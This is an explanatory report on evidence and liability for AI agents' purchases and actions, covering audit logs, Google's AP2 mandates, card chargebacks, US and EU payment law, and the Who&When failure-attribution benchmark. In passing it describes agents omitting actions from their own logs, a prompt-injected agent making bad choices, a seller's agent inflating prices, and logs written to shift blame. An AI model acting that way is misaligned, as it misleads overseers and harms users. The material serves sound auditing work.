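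The protocol's more serious weakness in this dispute is that it makes the evidence fair but doesn't make the timing fair. When a locked message arrives after an order that the mill hasn't yet accepted, the mill can guess that the message is a withdrawal and send its acceptance before signing the receipt. For offers and withdrawals, the firms would do better to send every message through a third party that records when it arrived, and to agree that a withdrawal takes effect when it reaches that third party.

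That gives the third party much more work. When timing matters less, as with a receipt for a delivered report, the firms can usually manage without a third party. In Zhou and Gollmann's *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997), the third party steps in only when one side can't get its evidence. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a similar "optimistic" exchange of signatures, in which either side can bring the exchange to a fair and timely end without the other's cooperation.

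### Three verdicts on a claim

Even with good records, somebody has to decide what they prove. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so by this standard nobody can check it, whatever the logs contain.

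An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records prove a single violation. It is supported only if they prove that no action is missing and that every action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Zhao uses the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The checkable version of this claim covers emails with attachments sent in March 2026. Before the agent sends each one, a signed-in person must have approved a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the exact file. Three systems keep separate records. The agent logs what it sends, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs what leaves the firm.

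| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three agree on the recipient and file, and a person approved the grant before the agent sent the email | Complied |
| Second | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant | Violated the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
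| Fourth | The gateway delivered an email from the agent's account that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

The second email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. The confirmation in the chat window doesn't change this, because the policy required a grant and the agent's own software had recorded the confirmation. The verdict doesn't rule out that the user meant to send the email, and Zhao leaves the question of legal responsibility to others. In a purchase, a signed payment mandate could serve the same purpose as a grant, since it would show, without relying on the agent's account, what the user had allowed.

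### Why integrity does not give completeness

The log's signatures and hash chain are valid, but the fourth email is missing from it. Zhao proves that this problem is general, assuming that the firm and its agent may omit actions from their log but never invent any, and that independent record keepers are accurate.

Two months can produce the same signed log even if the agent broke the rules in only one of them. In the first month, every email complied. In the second, the agent sent the same emails plus one without a grant, which it sent by a route that no independent record covers and left out of its log. The log's hashes, signatures and any checkpoint held by an outsider are also the same in both months, so an auditor who sees only these records must reach the same verdict for both. The auditor can only answer "undecidable", because "supported" would miss the violation in the second month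 and "contradicted" would report one in the first, when there was none.

A small experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, supports the same conclusion. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into records of an agent's work. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The chain had nothing to detect because it covered exactly what the software gave it.

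The outside record has to come from a system that the action must pass through. A mail gateway's log is useful only if every external email passes through the gateway. If the mill's agent can also accept orders through a chat service, even a complete email log won't show whether it accepted this order.

### The verdicts in a trade between two firms

In the email case, the three record keepers belonged to one firm, and two of them had no stake in the outcome. The bakery and the mill have no neutral record, and each has a motive to shade its own. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) accordingly treats each firm's log as useful for its own internal checks but not as settling a conflict with the other firm. Zhao's verdicts can also be used for single facts in the flour dispute:

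| Claim | Verdict on the two firms' own logs | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery ordered 4,000 sacks | Undecidable | The order, with the bakery's signature |
| The withdrawal reached the mill before it accepted | Undecidable | A third party's record of when both messages passed through |
| No withdrawal reached the mill before it accepted | Undecidable | A complete record, kept by an outsider, of everything delivered to the mill |

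No single document can prove that a withdrawal didn't arrive in time, although one can prove that it did. The mill doesn't have to prove that it didn't, because the burden of proof is on the bakery. A court, unlike an auditor, can't leave the point undecided, so it must find against the bakery on this point if the bakery can't prove that the withdrawal arrived in time.

A one-sided log can also be more useful to a court than the table suggests, because firms rarely invent entries that damage their own case. If the mill's log showed the withdrawal arriving at 10:02:12, three seconds before the acceptance, the bakery could rely on that entry without any outside record. An arrival time of 10:02:40 would help the mill, so that entry would deserve less weight.

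The firms could avoid many of these disputes by comparing records before they act. In a simulated negotiation from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the terms it was about to file (12 months, $7,900 a month and a 12 percent discount) and asked it to report any difference first. A similar message about the flour would have revealed the difference between 400 and 4,000 sacks before the mill loaded a lorry, but it would not have helped with a withdrawal still in transit.

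### Two designs for shared records

Alshammari and Bahsi store a bundle of evidence for each message that passes between two organisations. It contains the sender's signature, an inclusion proof and a signed checkpoint. The parties can also require a witness's signature, a receipt and proof that the sender had authority. They agree in advance which items a bundle must contain, so a missing receipt can count as a failure. A reviewer can check the bundle years later without access to either organisation's systems.

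In a test on 300 invented healthcare cases with four messages each, a prototype took just under a second to check an insurance claim, the most complicated message. The bundles were about 5 to 7 kilobytes. The software rejected all 17 deliberately corrupted bundles.

In a later test, the researchers replaced the scan result supporting a valid insurance claim with another genuine result from the same case and examination. The software accepted all 50 substitutions in each of two rounds. They then made each claim include a signed reference to the exact result it relied on, and the corrected software rejected all 200 wrong references they tried. A mill could similarly present the bakery's genuine signature on an older, larger order, so each acceptance should identify the exact order it accepts.

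The design is less helpful for the withdrawal. A receipt means the recipient has admitted the message for processing, which may be some time after it arrived. The recipient also supplies the time on the receipt, and the software checks only that its format is valid. In the prototype, the log and its witness used different keys but ran under the same administration. A real trade would need a witness that neither firm controls.

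In Srivastava's design, every participant sends hashes of its events to a shared timeline, which publishes a Merkle root on a public blockchain once a minute. The prototype built a tree of 50,000 events in 47 milliseconds and checked one event in about 0.01 milliseconds. The tests measured only hashing speed on a laptop, with no attackers and no firms in dispute.

The timeline would help only if the withdrawal and the acceptance fell into different batches and both firms submitted their events promptly. The blockchain fixes when a batch was published. It can't show that the mill held back an event for five minutes, and Srivastava acknowledges that the system cannot detect events that a participant never submits. The Consolidated Audit Trail handles this better because both sides report, which leaves a visible gap when one broker fails to report. Neither design provides a way to get a receipt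 from a firm that refuses to issue one.

### Cost, secrecy, stolen keys and false entries

Srivastava puts the price of a checkpoint on the main Ethereum blockchain at about $1.50. One a minute would cost $2,160 a day, or roughly 0.2 percent of $1 million in daily trade. That is about 30 times Srivastava's own estimate of less than 0.007 percent, although cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum could bring the cost down to that level. For a bakery that buys €8,400 of flour a week, a private checkpoint every minute would cost more than the flour. The firms could share checkpoints with thousands of others, or pay for one after each order.

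Firms will also hesitate to put their prices and customers into a shared record. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a design by Nguyen and Husain (2026), each organisation keeps its own signed log and stores only hashes of what its agents sent to their tools. But a hash alone doesn't hide a simple number. If a competitor knows the format of the bakery's orders and everything except the quantity, it can hash every quantity from 1 to 10,000 in well under a second and find the match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. The bakery must then keep both the entry and the random number to prove to a court what the hash stands for.

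Stolen keys are harder to deal with. Nguyen and Husain promise non-repudiation only as long as nobody has stolen the organisation's signing key. A thief with the bakery's key could order 4,000 sacks, and every check would pass. The bakery could also falsely claim a theft to escape an order it regrets. Alshammari and Bahsi want firms to keep dated records of which keys were valid and when any theft took place, but these records don't settle who pays for orders placed before anyone noticed the theft. The firms could agree in their procedure for attributing orders that the bakery is bound by any order signed with its key until it reports the theft. That would give the bakery a strong reason to guard its key and report a theft quickly, but it could owe a lot of money if the thief works fast.

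None of these measures prevents an agent from recording something false. If the bakery's agent writes "withdrawal sent" after a failed attempt, the hash chain preserves the false statement. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about shared ledgers, which cannot verify whether the information in them is true. Permanence can make matters worse, because a judge who hears that a log is tamper-proof may give its contents too much weight.

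### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A July 2026 amendment postponed this requirement. Zhao reports that the requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Other articles require providers and the organisations using these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

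An agent that buys flour would most likely be outside both groups, so the Act would not require the bakery or the mill to keep any records. Zhao also points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A system could comply with Article 12 and still leave an auditor unable to decide a claim about a missing email.

Technical standards may fill part of this gap. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records. According to Zhao, the minimum fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. A log that met this minimum could show that the bakery's agent placed an order without showing whether it was for 400 sacks or 4,000. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

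In the United States, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a July 2026 bill, comes closer to covering ordinary commerce because its record-keeping duty would generally apply to agents that act for users. But if Luitel is right that companies would not have to make their records linkable, the bakery and the mill could both comply and still bring the same two conflicting logs to court, unless their contract required signed messages or a third party to timestamp them.

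## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: signed permission and card disputes

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed messages to record what a user has allowed an AI agent to buy. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure logins. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now writing specifications for payments by agents, based partly on AP2. AP2's records are good evidence of whether a payment stayed within the user's limits, but they provide little evidence of whether the agent bought the right thing.

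### A purchase with the user present

Suppose a user asks her agent for a new water filter for her fridge, for no more than $100, and the agent finds one for $90. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, the purchase works like this:

1. The shop draws up a checkout, which lists the item and the price, and signs it.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the shop's signed checkout. The Payment Mandate names the shop, the card and the amount, and includes a hash of the checkout that ties the two mandates together.
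3. A "trusted surface" shows the user what she is approving. This is a screen that runs on ordinary software without an AI model, for instance in a phone's wallet. She approves with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the firm that holds her card details. That firm checks it and issues a token, which stands in for the card number.
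5. The agent gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches its own checkout, and its payment processor charges the card.
6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Articles about earlier versions often call these documents the Intent Mandate and the Cart Mandate. Version 0.2 has only Checkout and Payment Mandates, each of which can be "open" or "closed". A closed mandate covers one particular purchase, and both mandates described above are closed.

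The shop sees what the user bought, while the payment firms see only the amount, the card, the shop and a hash of the checkout. This protects her privacy, but if she later complains to her bank about the filter, the hash doesn't show which filter she bought. Someone has to get the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent, and AP2 doesn't yet specify how to do that or how long anyone must keep the mandate.

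AP2 also lets the agent's provider use its own key to sign the mandates that record the user's approval, after showing them to her on its own trusted surface. If she later denies approving the purchase, the main evidence against her comes from a firm that may be liable if she is right. Signing the mandates herself, with a credential from an independent issuer such as her bank, produces better evidence.

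### When the user is away

If the user wants the agent to buy the filter later without asking her again, she approves open mandates instead. These set limits, called constraints, and specify the cryptographic key the agent must use. When the agent finds a filter, it signs the closed mandates with that key and sends them with the open ones.

| Constraint | Where it is | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
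| Acceptable items, quantity and shops | Open Checkout Mandate | The shop |
| Amount, card, payees and payment dates | Open Payment Mandate | The credential provider, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |

The shop normally doesn't need to see the price limit, which makes it harder for a seller's agent to raise its price to that limit, as sellers' agents did in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

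All of these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the shop also uses an AI agent. A firm that doesn't recognise a constraint has to treat it as failed, and the user may then have to approve the purchase herself. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

A check like this would have stopped the order for 4,000 sacks of flour. If the bakery had signed an open mandate for 400 sacks, the mill's software would have had to reject a checkout for any other quantity. The mill would also have signed the checkout itself, so the two firms could hardly have ended up with different figures. AP2 wouldn't have helped with the bakery's withdrawal, because it leaves orders and cancellations to other systems.

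### A $120 filter under a $100 limit

Suppose the user is away and the agent tries to buy a filter for $120. The credential provider must compare the amount with her $100 limit and refuse to issue a token, so normally no money moves. A dispute arises only if the firms that should have checked the amount did not check it properly.

This could happen if a wallet confuses cents with dollars. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the maximum amount is a whole number of cents, so a $100 limit is written as 10000. But the example beneath that definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that read 10000 as dollars would let the agent spend up to $10,000.

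The user signed a mandate with a limit of $100, and the agent signed one with a price of $120, so the mandates establish almost immediately that the agent overspent. Nobody has to ask what the user meant or why the agent exceeded the limit. AP2's dispute procedure consists of recomputing the hashes and checking that the mandates and receipts belong together.

As Luitel points out, AP2's mandates don't determine who bears the loss. The payment firms seem most responsible, because checking the amount was their job, not the shop's. The size of the loss is also debatable. If the filter fits and the user keeps it, she has arguably lost only $20.

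The agent could also spend $120 by buying two $60 filters from different shops. Each payment is below $100, so each passes the amount check. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a mandate unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but it permits, and does not require, payment firms to refuse overlapping purchases. If they don't keep track, both payments go through. The evidence would still be clear afterwards, because both closed mandates refer to the same open one.

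### The wrong filter for $80

Now suppose the user asks for "a filter for my fridge". The agent decides that two models would work, the A20 and the A30, and lists both in the open Checkout Mandate. She approves the list, not knowing that only the A20 fits. The agent then buys an A30 for $80.

Every check succeeds. The price is under the limit, the item is on the list, and the shop delivers what it promised. The mandates would help the shop, since they show that the user approved the A30. *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online orders, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business".

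The user's best evidence is her original request and whatever she told the agent about her fridge. AP2's mandates don't include that conversation, partly for privacy, so it stays with the agent's provider. Luitel proposes that providers keep the original request alongside the structured limits, so investigators can check whether the agent translated it correctly. That record could support a claim against the provider, but not against a shop that never saw the conversation.

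The result would be different if the user had approved only the A20. The shop's software would then have had to reject the A30, and the mandate would settle the dispute as easily as it settles the one over $120. The result would also be different if the shop had falsely advertised the A30 as fitting her fridge. To prove this, the user would need a copy of the product page, because the sample checkout in AP2's documentation contains the product's title, price and return policy, not the advertising claims.

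### Permission to spend and good judgment

Wagman objects more generally that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A signature can prove what the user allowed, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or was free from outside incentives. Wagman wants mandates to also record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask the user first, such as before buying anything nonrefundable.

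AP2's documentation gives two answers. The first is that a signed mandate is stronger evidence of what the user wanted than a language model's interpretation of a conversation. This argument holds reasonably well when the user is present and reads the final checkout. It is less convincing when she is away, because the agent drafted the limits she approved, and she may not notice a mistake in them.

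The second answer is more modest and better. AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker because its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into a bad choice, the constraints still limit the damage. That is probably enough for a $100 filter, but in Wagman's example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget, the agent could stay within every limit and still lose the user thousands of dollars.

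Tighter constraints would help with some of this. AP2 lets developers define new ones, such as a rule that bookings must be refundable. But any firm that doesn't support a new constraint has to treat it as failed, so the agent could use it only with shops that had adopted it. Preferences like "somewhere the children will enjoy" are also hard to write as rules. If the user has to specify everything that could go wrong, she gains little from having an agent.

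### How a chargeback works

AP2 has no procedure for getting money back. If the user paid by card, she can complain to the bank that issued it, and the bank may start a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's rules. The shop's bank normally takes the money from the shop, which can accept the loss or send evidence to contest it.

For one type of Visa fraud dispute, the user's bank has 120 days from the purchase to open the dispute, according to the payment processor Elavon. The shop's side then has 30 days to contest it, the bank has 30 days to respond, and the shop's side has 10 days to escalate the case to arbitration by Visa, so the process can run for 190 days after the purchase. According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, Visa's rules for agent purchases set a 120-day retention period for order confirmations. If that period also starts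 at the purchase, the confirmation could be gone before the shop has to answer.

The burden of proof depends on the complaint. If the user denies making the purchase, the shop must show that she made it or took part in it. Visa has a standard method for this, Compelling Evidence 3.0, in which the shop produces two earlier, undisputed purchases on the same card that match the disputed one in details such as the device or internet address. Since April 2026, shops have been able to submit this evidence through a Visa service before a dispute begins. An agent will often buy from a shop that its user has never visited, so the shop will have no earlier purchases to show. A signed mandate would be much better evidence, but TinyFish reports that the public dispute guides provide no field for one.

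If the user says that the goods were not as described, the shop can compare its description with what it delivered. The A30 was exactly the filter the shop had described, so the comparison defeats her complaint. TinyFish also found no dispute code at Visa or Mastercard for a purchase that an agent misunderstood. A chargeback for the wrong filter would therefore probably fail.

The outcome of a dispute over the $120 purchase is harder to predict. The user could say she never authorised it, and the mandates would support her claim. But if her bank reverses the whole payment, the shop loses $120 although it couldn't see her limit and did nothing wrong. It would be fairer for the firm that issued the token to bear the loss.

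### Visa's and Mastercard's rules for agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent purchases to 18 April 2026. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the rules require an identity check and a token issued for the purpose. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens each tied to one authorised agent, and separate identifiers that let banks recognise agent purchases.

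The most important clause for disputes, as TinyFish quotes it, makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Read literally, this makes the user responsible for the $120 filter. The more sensible reading is that she is responsible only for what the agent does within her payment instructions, since the same rules require her to define them and they would be nearly pointless if exceeding them changed nothing. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* adds that a cardholder who denies an agent's purchase still uses the ordinary dispute category for online fraud, so her bank would have to apply the clause to a form designed for stolen cards.

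These rules already apply to real purchases. On 2 July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were buying from participating merchants across Europe on cardholders' instructions. TinyFish counts more than 30 banks and other card issuers taking part, along with four merchants.

Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents as of April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard handles agent payments through separate programmes, including Agent Pay and its "agentic tokens". It has also published Verifiable Intent, a specification for recording what a user authorised. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes the specification as designed to work with AP2. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, for agents that pay each other continuously, often in very small amounts.

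Both networks also have to fit agents' purchases into older categories. They distinguish payments that a cardholder makes in person or online from payments that a merchant collects later under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. A purchase that an agent makes from an unfamiliar shop while the user is away fits neither category. FBT Gibbons explains that 3-D Secure, the usual online security check, can also fail. The bank sees a data centre's internet address and no typing, so it texts a code that the agent can't receive. When 3-D Secure succeeds, the networks' rules generally shift fraud losses from the shop to the card issuer, so shops would benefit directly from a version that works for agents.

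The networks have made more progress on identifying agents than on dividing losses. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* calls the division between merchants, card issuers and agent platforms largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. Wagman thinks private standards are poorly suited to dividing losses because each company involved would rather have someone else bear them. Consumers also have rights under payment law that the companies can't remove by agreement.

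### Unauthorised payments in the United States

Regulation E is the main American rule for debit cards and bank transfers. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. The $80 payment for the wrong filter was probably authorised, because the user had approved the item and the limit.

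Regulation E's official commentary suggests that the $120 filter purchase would not count as unauthorised. If a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker who spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The same rule applied to an AI agent would make the user liable for the full $120. A bank could also call the filter she received a benefit.

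Under AP2, she can reasonably reply that she gave the agent permission to spend up to $100, never her card, and that another firm issued a token for more. This is more like a bank paying a cheque for more than its written amount than like lending someone a card, though a court could accept either comparison.

Credit cards come under a different statute, which also treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had apparent authority. That rule would normally favour the bank, but a signed limit could make it favour the user, because a firm that can see her $100 limit can't easily argue that the agent appeared to have permission to spend $120.

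American regulators have not resolved any of this. FBT Gibbons notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E, has not directly addressed agents that follow their settings but do something the user did not expect. In August 2025 the bureau asked for comments on the related question of who may act as a consumer's representative when requesting financial data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but Luitel points out that its initial work covers agents inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources.

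### Unauthorised payments in the EU and the UK

European law favours the user more. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 have the same rule. The user consented to at most $100, so she has a good argument that the $120 payment was unauthorised. If so, her payment provider would normally have to refund her by the end of the next business day.

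The provider has to prove that the payment was authenticated, correctly recorded and unaffected by any technical fault. Even then, the record doesn't necessarily prove that the user consented. This is nearly the opposite of how the courts treated Horizon's records. The provider could still argue that the user was grossly negligent, for example if she gave her password to a poorly secured agent. That argument is much weaker if the agent held only a limited mandate.

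Visa's clause on cardholder responsibility shouldn't change the outcome for a consumer, because providers can't contract out of these protections. But the law lets the provider and the user agree on how she gives consent, so a bank might write into its terms that an agent's signature counts as hers. It is doubtful that such a term could cover a payment above the limit she signed. Businesses have less protection, because a bank can agree with a larger firm such as the bakery chain that several of these rules don't apply.

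The rules on consent don't help with the wrong filter, because the user agreed to pay for it. In the EU and the UK, consumer law usually lets her cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and an unopened filter should qualify. US federal law gives her no such general right, so she would depend on the shop's return policy. The EU and UK right doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates or most passenger transport, so it wouldn't help the family in Wagman's example.

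Neither the directive nor the UK regulations mention AI agents. In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change retail finance.

### Stablecoin payments between agents

Agents can also pay each other in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The best-known method is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created in 2025. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) describes how it works. An agent requests data from a paid service, and the service replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer, an intermediary confirms it on a blockchain, and the service releases the data within seconds. Coinbase reported more than 160 million payments by agents on its Base network in June 2026.

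Once the transfer settles, x402 provides no way to reverse it. The stablecoin's issuer can often freeze tokens, but FBT Gibbons says issuers typically do this only at the request of a court or the police, not because a customer's agent bought the wrong thing. FBT Gibbons also thinks Regulation E does not apply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed extending it to some stablecoin payments in January 2025 but withdrew the proposal that May. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law enacted in July 2025, regulates issuers' reserves and redemptions but creates no comparable right to dispute a payment.

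AP2 works with x402 as well as with cards, so the user could have the same mandates if her agent paid $120 in stablecoins. She could prove just as easily that the agent exceeded her limit. But no bank could take the money back from the seller, so she would have to persuade the seller to refund her, or bring a claim against the wallet firm that approved the payment.

It is reasonable that many of these payments can't be reversed. If an agent buys data at two cents a request, a chargeback would cost far more than the payment, and a seller that has delivered the data can't take it back. Final payment also protects sellers from buyers who falsely deny a purchase. The risk is that an agent stuck in a loop could repeat a two-cent request 6,000 times and spend $120. A limit on each payment wouldn't stop this, but AP2's budget constraint would, because it limits total spending.

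For larger purchases, the buyer needs protection in place before it pays. It could pay into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, or the two sides could agree on an arbitrator who can release the money. If the bakery had paid €84,000 in stablecoins for 4,000 sacks, it would have to recover the money from the mill, whereas if it had an unpaid invoice, the mill would have to sue for payment.

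## The Who&When benchmark: finding which agent caused a failure

A signed mandate can show that an agent ordered too much, but not why. To recover its loss from its agent's provider, the bakery has to find the mistake in the agent's work, which may consist of dozens of steps by several cooperating AI agents. Computer scientists call this task failure attribution. In May 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, the first benchmark for it. It tests whether a language model can use the log of a failed run to identify the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error.

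### The decisive error

Call the run τ, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action that agent *i* took at step *t* with a correct one, let the run continue from there, and call the new run τ(*i*, *t*). The pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0,

which means that the correction would have turned failure into success. If several pairs meet this condition, the answer is the one with the earliest step.

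Suppose the bakery's purchasing software consists of two agents, a planner that works out how much flour to buy and a buyer that deals with the mill. The bakery needs 10,000 kilograms, or 400 sacks of 25 kilograms.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would a correction have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Checks the stock and finds that the bakery needs 10,000 kg | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Planner | Divides by 2.5 kg a sack and gets 4,000 sacks | Yes |
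| 3 | Buyer | Confirms the price of €21 | Nothing to correct |
| 4 | Buyer | Orders 4,000 sacks without looking at past orders | Yes |

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have led to an order for 400 sacks. Step 2 came first, so the answer is the planner at step 2.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition. The agent at fault is the one acting at the earliest point when failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching the mistake, that agent is at fault for missing it. If the bakery had told the buyer to compare every order with past ones, the buyer would be at fault instead, at step 4.

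### The original results

Who&When contains 184 logs. Of these, 126 average nine steps and come from teams of agents that software assembled for each task. The other 58 average 29 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team that Microsoft researchers designed by hand. Each software-assembled team counts as a separate system, so the benchmark covers 127 systems including Magentic-One. Human experts labelled each log with the one agent and one step they judged responsible for the failure.

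The researchers tried three ways of asking a model to judge:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model sees the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers decisive.
- **Binary search:** the model picks the half of the log that contains the error, then halves that part again, until one step is left.

The Who&When paper reports that the best method found the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. Both figures are correct, but they belong to different methods. The all-at-once method averaged 53.5 percent for the agent, and the step-by-step method averaged 14.2 percent for the step. Each figure is an average of four results for GPT-4o, on short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task. The four step-by-step results were 25.5 and 15.3 percent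 on the short logs and 7.0 and 8.8 percent on the long ones. A user who took the agent from one method and the step from the other could get answers that contradict each other.

### Newer models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

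| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

These models find the right step far more often than GPT-4o did, but only about half the time on short logs. Judging by the percentages, the test used 28 long logs, so a single log changes a result by 3.6 points. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on all 126 short logs. GPT-5.5 found the right step in 45.2 percent of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in 45.2 to 50 percent, and random guessing in 11.9 percent.

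Zheng and colleagues also found that small models hold more information about the faulty step than their answers show. Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14 percent of the short logs, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found it in 48 percent. The classifier gives each step a score but no reasons, so it would be of little use to a party who wants to contest the result.

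### Misleading scores

Who&When is small, and its labels depend on human judgment. Its successor, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures that its creators caused deliberately. For each one, they replayed the start of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew what caused each failure.

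An inserted error can leave traces unrelated to its effect. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step in isolation. In the two systems whose logs include the agents' reasoning, it picked the faulty step 95 to 100 percent of the time. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs scored almost 100 percent, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points but had initially scored below 60 percent.

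A vendor could therefore advertise near-perfect benchmark accuracy for a tool that fails on real disputes. A firm that knew which cues the tool relied on could also write its agent's log to shift the blame elsewhere without falsifying any orders.

### Rerunning the failure

Most of these tests reward a model for matching a label, even though the definition depends on what would have happened after a correction. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, describes a judge model that estimates that outcome from the log, without rerunning anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a finished log isn't enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

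*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a proposed correction works. The researchers simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. A model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. From the success rate of these runs, they subtracted that of five runs in which the agent repeated its original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and corrected nothing, 27.7 percent succeeded.

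Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate on 62 failures by 51.3 points, the largest gain among 13 models. GPT-6 Astra's corrections raised it by 42.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 36.1, although the Claude model ran below its highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

In one refund case, nine of the 13 models attributed the failure to step 43, a faulty email to the customer. Their replacement emails led to success in four or five runs out of five, compared with one in five for the original. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead chose step 34, where they would have had the agent look up an order. That correction worked in three runs out of five, compared with none for the original action. Under the Who&When definition, the earlier step is arguably the decisive one, but correcting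 the later step worked more reliably. The definition assumes that a correction either makes a run succeed or doesn't, but with language models it often only changes the probability of success.

### What fuller logs add

The logs in Who&When contain each agent's output but not all of its input. In the flour example, such a log would show the planner dividing by 2.5 kilograms, but not where it got that number. If the planner copied it from the mill's online catalogue, the mill made the original mistake.

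Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with the full input to every step, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. With these logs, their best method that didn't rerun anything found the right agent 66 percent of the time and the right step 30 percent of the time. With outputs alone, its accuracy fell to 54 and 17 percent. Rerunning parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33 percent. They used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones would probably do better with either kind of log. They also judged that at least 21 percent of the Who&When logs contain too little information for even a better model to give a reliable answer.

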